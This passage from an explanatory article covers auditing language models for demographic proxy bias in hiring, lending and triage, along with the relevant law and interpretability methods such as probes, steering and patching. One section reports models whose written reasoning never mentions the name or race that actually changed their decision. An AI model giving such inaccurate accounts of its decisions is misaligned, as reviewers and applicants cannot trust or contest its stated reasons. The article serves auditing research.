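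Three of the four models denied the application significantly more often when it came from the minority area. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications from mostly white areas. But the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, so the models didn't have to infer it from a ZIP code. The prompt also omitted credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood. The study's matching method would work equally well with ZIP codes alone, which would be the more relevant test for an employer or lender that provides only an address.

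### What the stated reasons leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, or give reasons with the answer. A reviewer might check these explanations for signs that race or income affected a decision. Karvonen and Marks examined the explanations in cases where the models' decisions showed a significant gap. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any that mentioned race or gender.

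They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but its reasoning never acknowledged them. One résumé described a military technician with an engineering degree. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model offered an interview, saying the skills from government work were "transferable". When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it rejected him, partly citing his mainly government and military experience. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a reviewer would have to read both to notice the inconsistency.

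Wong likewise found that, in 2,100 responses to patients who gave a ZIP code, Gemini never mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the ZIP code itself. It cited the same clinical warning signs whatever it recommended.

A larger study, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), confirms that this is common but shows it isn't universal. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software proposed traits that might matter, made two versions of each application that differed in one trait, and checked whether the decisions differed. If they did, another model checked whether the reasoning had cited the trait. The researchers called an effect unverbalized if the reasoning cited the trait in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

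In hiring, five of the seven models had unverbalized preferences of about 3 to 5 points for women, and five had similar-sized ones for candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. The hiring test used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks, so it isn't fully independent of their audit, but the loan and admissions tests used other data and found similar preferences. In one loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

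Grok 4.1 Fast's responses often mentioned race. For one racial trait, 67.5% of its ordinary responses did so, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. One response described a candidate named Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". Grok's admissions responses cited demographics as a point in an applicant's favor, while its lending responses noted them and called them irrelevant.

Such a remark shows that the model inferred the attribute, but not whether the attribute affected the decision. The checking software sometimes counted a mere mention of the attribute as a reason for the decision. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers 84% of the time.

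An auditor can learn more from stated reasons by comparing them across both versions of an application, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Their models had to choose from nine standard reasons for each denial, including "Other", which is too vague for an applicant to correct or dispute. Mistral 7B denied applications from minority and white areas at almost the same rate, so an audit of decisions alone would have found little. But when it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason 51.3% of the time for the version with the Hispanic area and 7.7% of the time for the version with the white area.

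Some of the other reasons had no basis in the application. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black areas in Georgia and 45.9% of denials for the matching white areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

The reasons human reviewers give can be unreliable in a similar way. When Earnest's employees rejected an applicant, they chose the reasons from a menu. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, versions of that menu left out some of the educational variables the company's models used. An employee whose real reason was missing picked a different one. An investigator who read only the rejection letters could have missed that the applicant's college had counted against them.

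## Judging whether reliance on an identifier is justified

When Gemini sent more patients from poorer ZIP codes to the emergency room, it may have been applying a stereotype or accounting for poor access to care. A swap audit can't tell which, because it measures how much a model relies on a field but not how much reliance is justified. So Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested models on simulated patients, for whom they had set what each field predicts.

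### Comparing reliance with what a field predicts

Each prompt describes two patients, each by a list of numbers, and asks which should have priority. In the main version, each patient has twelve fields. Eight always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two groups. The groups stand in for a protected attribute such as race and never appear in the prompt. The researchers choose how much the proxies contribute to risk, from nothing to about a third of its variation. The prompt also includes eighty example patients with risk scores, so the model can infer which fields matter.

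To measure reliance, the researchers pick one patient in each pair, the target, and calculate what the target's proxy values would be in each group. They keep everything else the same and compare how often the model chooses the target. The difference is the proxy-specific effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\bigl(s_p(1)-s_p(0)\bigr).$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, and $s_p(a)$ is the share of requests in which the model chooses the target in pair $p$ when the proxies are set for group $a$ (0 or 1). The model receives each version of a pair twice, with the patients in opposite orders, so $s_p(a)$ is 0, ½ or 1. Averaging over both orders cancels any constant tendency to choose the patient listed first. With 99 pairs in two orders, an effect of 24 percentage points means the swap moved a net 48 of 198 choices toward the target.

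Wu and Xiao then make the same swaps for two references. One is the true rule that generated the risks, which shows what someone with perfect knowledge would do. The other is a Bayesian regression fitted to the same eighty examples, which shows what someone could learn from them. It estimates the weight of each field as

$$\hat{\theta} = (X^\top X + 0.25\,I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $X$ contains the examples' fields and $Y$ their risk scores. This is ordinary regression, except that the added term pulls every weight slightly toward zero. If the model's effect is clearly larger than the reference's, the model relies on the proxies too much. If it is clearly smaller, the model relies on them too little.

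The regression is a demanding standard because it is given both the form of the risk function, a weighted sum of the fields, and the amount of noise in the scores, while the language model has to infer both.

### Reliance on fields that predicted nothing

When the proxies contributed nothing to risk, the regression's average effect was zero. The language models still relied on them, with effects of 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. This favored patients from the group with higher proxy values, although no model was given any patient's group.

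The researchers next increased the proxies' real contribution to risk in steps, which raised the regression's effect from 0 to 23 points. They fitted a line to each model's effect against the regression's, where a slope of 1 would mean the model adjusted fully to the increase and 0 would mean it didn't adjust. The average slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. Two repeated runs of GPT gave a slope of 0.28, so GPT may adjust somewhat more.

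DeepSeek's results show why a swap audit needs a reference:

| Proxies' contribution to risk | DeepSeek's effect | Regression's effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| About a third of the variation | 21 | 23 | −2 |

DeepSeek's effect is 24 points when the proxies predict nothing, all of it error, and 21 points when they are informative, which is about right. An auditor who saw only these effects would report almost the same finding in both cases. DeepSeek's reliance hardly changed, so the close match in the informative case didn't come from learning from the examples. The match may also depend on the method. When the researchers sampled a later DeepSeek version twenty times per prompt, its effects were 17 and 16 points, which would fall short of the reference when the proxies are informative.

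The models may be poor at learning the weights of any field from examples. With twelve fields and uninformative proxies, Sonnet ranked 30% of pairs wrongly, compared with 2% for the regression. In a smaller test where the prompt stated the weights, Sonnet followed them and ignored the uninformative proxies. An employer who knew the right weights could also state them in the prompt, but wouldn't need a model, since a spreadsheet could rank the applicants.

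Reliance has to be measured separately from accuracy. In two six-field tests that differed only in the examples, Sonnet's error rates were similar (27% and 26%), but its reliance on the proxies was 10 points in one test and −8 in the other.

### Ordered labels and hospital records

Part of the excess seems to come from treating a higher number as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands and labeled them with either "level 1" to "level 4" or arbitrary two-letter codes, which contained the same information but had no obvious order. The proxies again predicted nothing.

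| Model | Effect with ordered labels | Effect with arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on ordered labels than on arbitrary codes, though DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Order isn't the only cause of this reliance, because Qwen still showed a 10-point effect with arbitrary codes.

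These results suggest that auditors should look closely at income bands, credit tiers and neighborhood deprivation scores, which are ordered and often correlate with race. The results are less reassuring about ZIP codes and colleges, which also have no natural order. Unlike an invented code, a college such as Spelman is discussed extensively in a model's training data.

Field names also affect reliance. Calling the proxies neighborhood and occupation measures instead of biomarkers reduced reliance by 7 to 21 points when models were given no examples, perhaps partly because a high "community health index" sounds positive. Every model still relied on the renamed fields when given eighty examples. An audit should therefore use the employer's real field names and prompt.

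The researchers also tested Sonnet on real records of diabetes patients from US hospitals, asking which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and the source of the admission, such as a referral. The reference rule used neither. It predicted readmission from nine clinical fields, though not very well. If the target patient was Black, the researchers replaced the insurer and admission source with values typical of similar white patients, and vice versa.

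The average effect was only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. But the replacement left both fields unchanged for 821 of the 1,200 targets and rarely moved anyone into or out of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. So the researchers changed the insurer directly, from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, under a new rule in which Medicaid did predict risk. Sonnet's choices shifted by 40 points, while the rule justified a shift of 10.

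The average may be near zero mostly because the replacement seldom changed the insurer, so it doesn't show that Sonnet ignores insurance. Wu and Xiao caution, however, that the two tests also differ in other ways. An auditor who finds little average effect should check how many files the replacement changed.

### Where a reference would come from in practice

Nobody knows the true rule for real job applicants. The auditor of the Atlanta employer could fit a regression to past employees' records to see how much a college or ZIP code predicts performance. But the employer knows only how the people it hired performed, so the regression would provide little evidence about those it rejected.

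The outcome itself may also be biased. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used its past admissions decisions to build a program for sorting applications in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. A reference fitted to those decisions would have counted this bias as evidence, and a model that reproduced the bias would have passed.

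Choosing a more objective outcome doesn't always help. In another of his examples, a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants tend to be poorer and live farther from work, they will score worse even if they are better at the job. Their addresses would accurately predict lateness, but the company would still have to defend giving lateness so much weight.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

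US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, for example by rejecting Imani Washington because she is Black. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group, without adequate justification. Rejecting everyone from her ZIP code may have a disparate impact, even if nobody considered race.

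Statistical accuracy doesn't generally excuse disparate treatment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that charged women more because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Court ruled against the plan because many women don't outlive the average man.

Accuracy matters more in a disparate impact case. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that workers traditionally had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. If the employer responded that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, the workers could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed. An employer would struggle to justify a model that relies heavily on a field that predicts nothing. A model that gives the field the right weight is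 easier to defend, but the employer might still lose if a skills test would work as well and exclude fewer Black applicants.

Proxies don't fit neatly into these categories. If a model infers an applicant's race from her attendance at Spelman College and marks her down for it, the effect is the same as if her file had stated her race, but the employer may not have intended the effect or known about it. The models in Wu and Xiao's simulation raise a different problem because they favored one group without inferring anything about groups.

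### US federal policy

The federal government has been retreating from disparate impact. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office said that disparate impact liability should cover only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer equally well.

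In October 2026, the EEOC was close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines and had sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In July, it had voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC argues that it doesn't need these reports to enforce the law and that they may encourage discrimination. Without them, outsiders would find it harder to notice a disparity. The Education Department dropped its disparate impact standard for schools the same month (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*).

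These changes affect what federal agencies pursue, but Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and agencies can't repeal a statute. Workers can still sue, and the courts don't have to accept the Justice Department's interpretation. Employers also have to follow state law, and some states are moving in the opposite direction.

### Illinois and California

Illinois law is unusual in naming a particular identifier, the ZIP code. Since January 1, 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", and separately from using ZIP codes "as a proxy for protected classes", as quoted in Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024). The law covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, according to the bill summary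 in LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024).

The ZIP code clause is open to dispute because the word "proxy" is ambiguous in the way Tschantz identified. The clause might bar an employer's model from using ZIP codes whenever they correlate with race, or only when they stand in for race in the model's decisions. The difference matters to an employer who uses ZIP codes to estimate commuting time. The clause does not cover names or colleges, but the broader ban on discriminatory effects could.

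The Illinois Department of Human Rights announced proposed rules in May 2026 and took comments until June 29, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026). By the department's description, the rules cover when and how employers must tell workers about AI and the deadlines for complaints, but not what counts as a proxy. Individuals can file a charge with the state or sue, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*.

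California's employment regulations, in effect since October 1, 2025, define a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act" (California Civil Rights Council, *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025). By this definition, a degree from Spelman is a proxy whether or not any model uses it as one. During the drafting, the advocacy group TechEquity (2024) cautioned against the word "correlated". The definition doesn't quantify "closely", so an employer would have to choose a threshold such as Sharma's.

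California's employment AI regulations prohibit automated systems and selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate on a protected basis, "subject to any available defense", so using a proxy is not automatically illegal. If a neutral-looking tool has an adverse impact, the employer has to show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025).

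Disparate treatment requires that the protected attribute was a substantial factor in the denial, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but it need not have been the only cause. A swap audit is useful evidence, though it would still have to separate race from everything else the identifier suggests.

The regulations provide only that evidence of anti-bias testing, or its absence, is relevant to a claim or defense, along with the quality of the tests, their results and the employer's response. An employer who found a large gap and did nothing could therefore have made its position worse by testing, although Mayer Brown describes testing as a defense for employers.

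### European rulings on inferred data

European data protection law can apply before anyone makes a decision. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion and certain other traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In *OT*, a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data from which such traits can be inferred indirectly. Lithuania had published officials' declarations of interests online, where the name of a spouse or partner could reveal an official's sexual orientation.

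The Court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a case about a pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' order details were health data, even though the inference about their health was only probable because they might be buying for someone else.

Neither case was about an ordinary surname or address. If the same reasoning applied to every name that suggests ethnic origin, most personnel files would fall under Article 9, which would be hard to work with. A narrower reading would cover names only when an organization uses them to infer the trait, but a language model can make that inference without being asked.

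### The dispute over group averages

Almost nobody defends giving weight to a field that predicts nothing, but people disagree about using predictive fields, because that means judging a person partly by the average of a group.

Suppose that two applicants each score 70 on a skills test. The test isn't perfect, and 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real skill. One applicant's group averages 50 and the other's averages 60. The best statistical estimate of each applicant's skill combines the score with the group average:

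$$\text{estimate} = 0.8 \times \text{score} + 0.2 \times \text{group average}.$$

The estimates are 66 and 68. If the employer requires 67, it will hire only one of two people who did equally well on the test.

Supporters of using the group average point out that it helps the employer make fewer mistakes overall. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly individual assessment also depends on generalizations. For example, an employer who prefers applicants with economics degrees is relying on how those graduates perform on average, even though some people without the degree would do the job better. Ignoring a group average can also hurt members of the group, such as when a doctor disregards age or ancestry in deciding whom to screen for a disease.

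Opponents reply that the applicant from the lower-scoring group has to score higher to get the same job, because of other people's results. This objection is in line with California's employment regulations, under which employers should evaluate people on individual skills, knowledge and abilities, and not on "characteristics generally attributed to a group" (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 2 § 11006*). The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that treating people as individuals allows the use of statistics but requires paying attention to what they have made of their own lives. On this view, a degree counts differently from race because the applicant chose it and worked for it.

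An accurate average can also be the result of earlier discrimination. If a group scores lower because its schools received less money, using the average disadvantages its members a second time. If many employers use the same average, the same people lose out each time, whereas ordinary errors would tend to affect different people. Other averages look accurate but are not. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who watch an immigrant neighborhood more closely than others with the same crime rate. They record more crime there, and a system trained on their records learns to rate immigrants as more likely to commit crimes.

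Schauer's point about degrees is hard to answer, but it doesn't show that all generalizations are equally acceptable. Whether one is acceptable depends a lot on whether the employer could get better evidence about the individual. In the example above, if the employer switched to a test in which 95% of the variation reflected real skill, the estimates would be 69 and 69.5, and both applicants would be hired.

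## Finding the attribute in a model's activations

A swap audit can't easily separate a model's response to race from its response to everything else an identifier suggests. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can look for more direct evidence in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The usual tool is a probe, the small classifier described earlier. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet seldom reveal its activations, so most of this research uses open models such as Llama and Gemma.

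### Training a probe

Suppose the auditor of the Atlanta employer wants to know whether the model infers race from a name. The auditor takes several thousand people whose race is on record, such as North Carolina voters, puts each name into the same short application and runs each version through the model. For each one, the auditor saves the activations at a chosen layer and position in the text.

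The token position matters because the activations at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The last token of the name is a natural choice, since by then the model has read the whole name. Another is the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. Some researchers instead average over all the tokens, which can dilute the information from one name in a long document. Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer because they don't know in advance which layer will work best. They should choose the best probe using one set of names and report its accuracy on another, because the highest of many scores is partly due to chance.

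For an attribute with several categories, the standard probe is a softmax classifier:

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top h + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top h + b_k)}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and each category $c$, such as Black or Hispanic, has its own weights $w_c$ and constant $b_c$. The probe computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each $w_c$ is a direction in activation space, and moving the activations along it raises the score for that category.

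The last step is to test the probe on names that were absent from training. Llama 2 13B, for example, has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, and a linear probe has a weight for each. A probe that large can usually separate 5,000 training names perfectly even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on them doesn't show that it has found the attribute. If Imani appears in both the training and the test applications, the probe may have learned only that this one name goes with "Black", rather than anything Imani has in common with Lakisha. The auditor should also make sure that no surname appears in both sets.

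### Controls for a probe

The simplest control is the random-label check described earlier. If a probe trained on shuffled race labels beats chance on new names, the test is flawed, for example because the same people appear in both the training and test sets.

Another control is to train a similar classifier on the raw input, such as the letter pairs in each name. American names that end in "a" are more often women's, so a probe for sex may find little that isn't visible in the spelling. If the probe scores 90% and the spelling classifier 88%, the probe is poor evidence that the model added information beyond the spelling. If the spelling classifier scores only 60%, the probe's extra accuracy probably comes from what the model learned in training.

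Activations from before the first layer can serve the same purpose, because they depend only on which tokens are in the text. Van Koevering and Field (2026) report such a comparison in *It's How You Ask*. They gave Llama 3.2 3B two versions of workplace requests, one with hedges and other wording more common among women ("maybe", "lovely") and one without. Probes distinguished the versions with about 50% accuracy before the first layer and 96% after it. The 50% is suspicious because the versions contain different words, so a classifier that only counted words should have beaten chance easily. The researchers may have extracted those activations wrongly.

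The most demanding control tests whether the probe transfers to a different kind of identifier. If a probe trained only on names also labels graduates of Spelman and Howard as Black, it is detecting something other than spelling that the names and colleges share. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the model could represent race along one direction for names and another for colleges.

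A low score may also mean that too few of the inputs reveal the attribute. Hai and Li (2026) work out the consequences in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* They measure a probe by its AUC, which comes from ranking pairs of people, one from each group. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the inputs contains a revealing detail and the rest contain none. When neither person in a pair has such a detail, the ranking is a coin toss, so even a probe that reads every detail perfectly can reach only

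$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

If 30% of applications contain a name or college that reveals the attribute, and the rest contain no clue to it, a probe's AUC can reach at most about 0.76. Many published probes score close to 1 because every test sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she".

Small samples make probe results harder to interpret. With 50 test applications from each group, the AUC of a probe that guesses at random varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. An auditor who measures 0.55 has learned almost nothing and should report that the test was too small, not that the model doesn't encode the attribute.

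### What probes read about a chatbot's users

Much of the work on what chatbots infer about people builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes an interface that shows a user's apparent age, sex, education and socioeconomic status while the user chats with Llama 2 13B. The user can change any of these and see how the answer changes.

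They had no real conversations labeled with these traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generate 13,900 synthetic ones. They added "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, to the end of each conversation and trained a probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would name the trait. The best probes were right on 94% to 98% of held-out conversations, depending on the trait. Accuracy generally rose with each layer, which they take as a sign that the probes weren't simply reading the raw text.

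The dashboard was less accurate with real people. In a test with nineteen participants, it was right about age, sex and education 78% of the time after six messages. Averaged over all messages, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The training conversations may explain part of the drop in accuracy with real people. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) points out that the models that wrote those conversations conveyed a user's traits mostly through stereotypes.

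Neplenbroek and her coauthors used a stricter design, in effect a transfer test. They trained probes on introductions in which a user either stated a trait or gave no information about it. They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never stated the trait but mentioned foods, hobbies and other interests stereotypically associated with a group. When the interests were stereotypically Asian, such as liking miso soup, the probe on Gemma 2 9B labeled 98.8% of users Asian, compared with 7.4% when the interests were neutral. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

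Asking the models directly would not have revealed this. When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when one such user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama's story described Korean street food and K-pop.

### Information that a model may not use

In *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention*, Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained five types of neural network to predict whether patients would die in the hospital, using data from their first 48 hours in intensive care. They then trained a probe, a single linear layer, to predict the patient's sex from the activations just before the output. The probe worked for all five types and on both hospital datasets used for this task, though nobody had trained the networks to identify sex.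 As with any probe, this doesn't show that the networks used what it found.

The networks may have used sex because it helps predict survival. Or they may have passed along measurements such as hemoglobin, which differs on average between men and women, without using sex itself. The probe would succeed either way. The same layer also revealed patients' other illnesses, including chronic ones that were barely associated with death in the data.

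Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to each request. A probe identified the sex associated with the name 71.7% of the time, but the name had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies. They conclude that the model encodes this cue without using it. However, the replies appear to have come from GPT-4, while the probe used activations from Llama 3.2 3B, so the two findings may not describe the same model. The list of names was also short, so the probe may have learned to recognize individual names.

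Many probing studies find an attribute in a model's activations but don't test whether the model uses it. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) states that it cannot show whether the representations it found affect the text a model writes, because it did not intervene on them. Testing for use requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

### Steering: adding a direction

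Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction, often taken from a probe, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Chen and colleagues steered Llama 2 toward opposite traits, such as male and female, and gave GPT-4 the two answers to the same question. They counted a success if GPT-4 matched each answer to the right trait, so guessing would succeed about half the time. They compared the original probes with a second set, trained on the last token of the user's own message.

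| Probe | Measure | Age | Sex | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Original | Steering success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Second set | Accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Second set | Steering success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The second set of probes was slightly worse at reading every trait but better at changing the answers, so an auditor who steers only with the most accurate probe could underestimate how much a trait can affect the output. Some of the effects were serious. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When it was steered toward low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available.

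Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. For example, in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) collected sentences from a supposed expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and a novice, then subtracted the novice sentences' mean activations from the expert sentences'. They scored each candidate's competence by projecting the candidate's activations onto the resulting direction. They then steered three models as the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job.

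| Model | Hired, steered toward novice | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering Llama toward "novice" more than halved its hiring rate. But without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher competence scores than the ones it hired, so its ordinary decisions can't have depended on this direction in the simple way that the steering results suggest. Adding a random direction of the same length is a useful check, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. The auditor should also keep the push within the range of differences between real applications.

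Fuentes and Mueller found no significant difference by race or sex in either hiring rates or competence scores. (They state in their discussion that the internal signals differ between groups in the hiring task, but their detailed results for race and sex do not support this.) The null result is weak evidence because there were only 111 résumés and Llama hired almost everyone. The résumés came from Karvonen and Marks, who found larger gaps only after adding details about the employer.

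Stated income did affect the answers in another of Fuentes and Mueller's tests, in which users asked career questions. All three models answered users who described themselves as high-income at a different reading level than users who described themselves as low-income.

### Patching: copying activations between inputs

Patching replaces some of a model's activations on one input with its activations on another. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked the open model OLMo 7B to describe typical patients with various conditions. It made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers then ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the MLP output at "Male" in a middle layer, and copied it to the last token of the condition's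 name in the original request.

Copying the activations at their original size did not change the patient's sex. When the researchers at least doubled them, the model described every patient as male, while the rest of the description stayed much the same. Activations taken from the word "prostate" had the same effect, so the model had associated being male with a word that only implies it. Patching one layer had a weaker effect on race than on sex. Patching several neighboring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

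Patching can also show where a name affects a decision. Suppose the employer's model gives Emily Olson's application a 60% chance of an interview and Imani Washington's otherwise identical application 52%. The auditor copies one layer's activations at the end of Emily's name into Imani's application, and Imani's chance rises to 58%. That position and layer account for 6 points of the 8-point gap. The auditor can repeat this for each layer and position to trace the effect through the model.

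Copying all the activations at a name also transfers whatever the name suggests about age and class, so it has the same weakness as a swap audit. To test race more specifically, the auditor can copy only the part that lies along the race direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{(h' - h)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

where $h$ comes from Imani's application, $h'$ from Emily's, and $w$ is the direction found by the probe. If this closes most of the gap, the model is probably using something close to race. Because the change is no larger than the real difference between the two applications, the result is also better evidence of ordinary use than strong steering is.

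*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies cues such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. The more a cue shifted the activations in certain layers, the more it changed the model's recommendations. Removing the shift in activations reduced the effect on recommendations.

### Race in toxic statements and clinical notes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) started with probes and then examined individual neurons in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained softmax probes on the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens. One dataset contained machine-written toxic statements about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people. The other contained sentences from real clinical notes about white, Black and Asian patients. Some of these notes state the patient's race, while others only imply it, for instance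 by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin.

| Model | Toxic statements | Notes that state race | Notes that imply race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.9% | 90.4% | 81.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.2% | 90.7% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 94.0% | 80.5% |

Unequal group sizes may partly explain why the probes did better on notes that state race. On macro-F1, which weights each group equally, the probes scored 0.70 to 0.85 on these notes and 0.74 to 0.80 on the others.

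To interpret the directions, the researchers used the model's own output step to find the tokens most strongly associated with each one. For notes that state race, these included "Asian", "African" and "black". For notes that imply race, they included places, such as Haiti and Nigeria for Black patients and Vietnam and Korea for Asian patients. The top words for white patients included "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the language mentioned most often for white patients in the data. A classifier using a direction learned from these notes might not label Emily Olson as white, which is a good reason to test whether the direction transfers.

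Not every direction was interpretable. On the toxic statements, Qwen's direction for Black people was most strongly associated with fragments of computer code and unrelated words, although the probe as a whole was about as accurate as Mistral's.

Hu and colleagues next searched the last four MLP layers for neurons linked to each direction. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. They ranked neurons by how closely these vectors matched a race direction and kept those among the top 20 whose favored words clearly fit the group. One Llama neuron favored "China" and "Beijing", and another favored Chinese surnames such as Huang, Wang and Chen. The surname neuron suggests how a model could link an identifier to an ethnic group, though the researchers didn't test it on people's names. Since they had selected neurons by their words, they also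 checked whether the neurons were more active on text about the matching group. The matches were clear for Latino people in Llama and Qwen but weak for Asian and Native American people.

Finally, they asked each model to name the patient's race from notes that only imply it. Llama labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. This was also Qwen's most common error, but Qwen made it only 27 times. Mistral's most common error was labeling white patients as Black, which happened 16 times. The researchers then made the activations of neurons linked to the wrong label strongly negative by multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5.

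Flipping the neurons found from notes that state race eliminated the wrong label in all three models. Qwen then gave the correct answer every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Flipping the neurons found from notes that imply race left substantial bias. In Llama, these neurons had been more active than the first set, so high activity was a poor guide to influence. Stronger interventions damaged the models. At four times the original strength, Qwen gave no valid label in 63% of cases.

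The success with the first set may be less impressive than it looks, because those neurons promote words such as "Asian" and are close to the output. Suppressing them could stop a model from writing "Asian" without changing what it had inferred about the patient. With only three labels to choose from, the model would still often pick the right one. Hu and colleagues also tested only which race the models named, not their diagnoses or treatment decisions.

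## Removing identifiers from the input

If a model rates people lower because of their name or college, the simplest remedy is to remove that information from its input. The Atlanta employer can do this in several ways, each with a different drawback.

| Change | In Imani Washington's file | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the field | No line for the college | The model loses whatever the college says about her training |
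| Insert a neutral token | "[COLLEGE]" | The same loss, though sentences stay readable |
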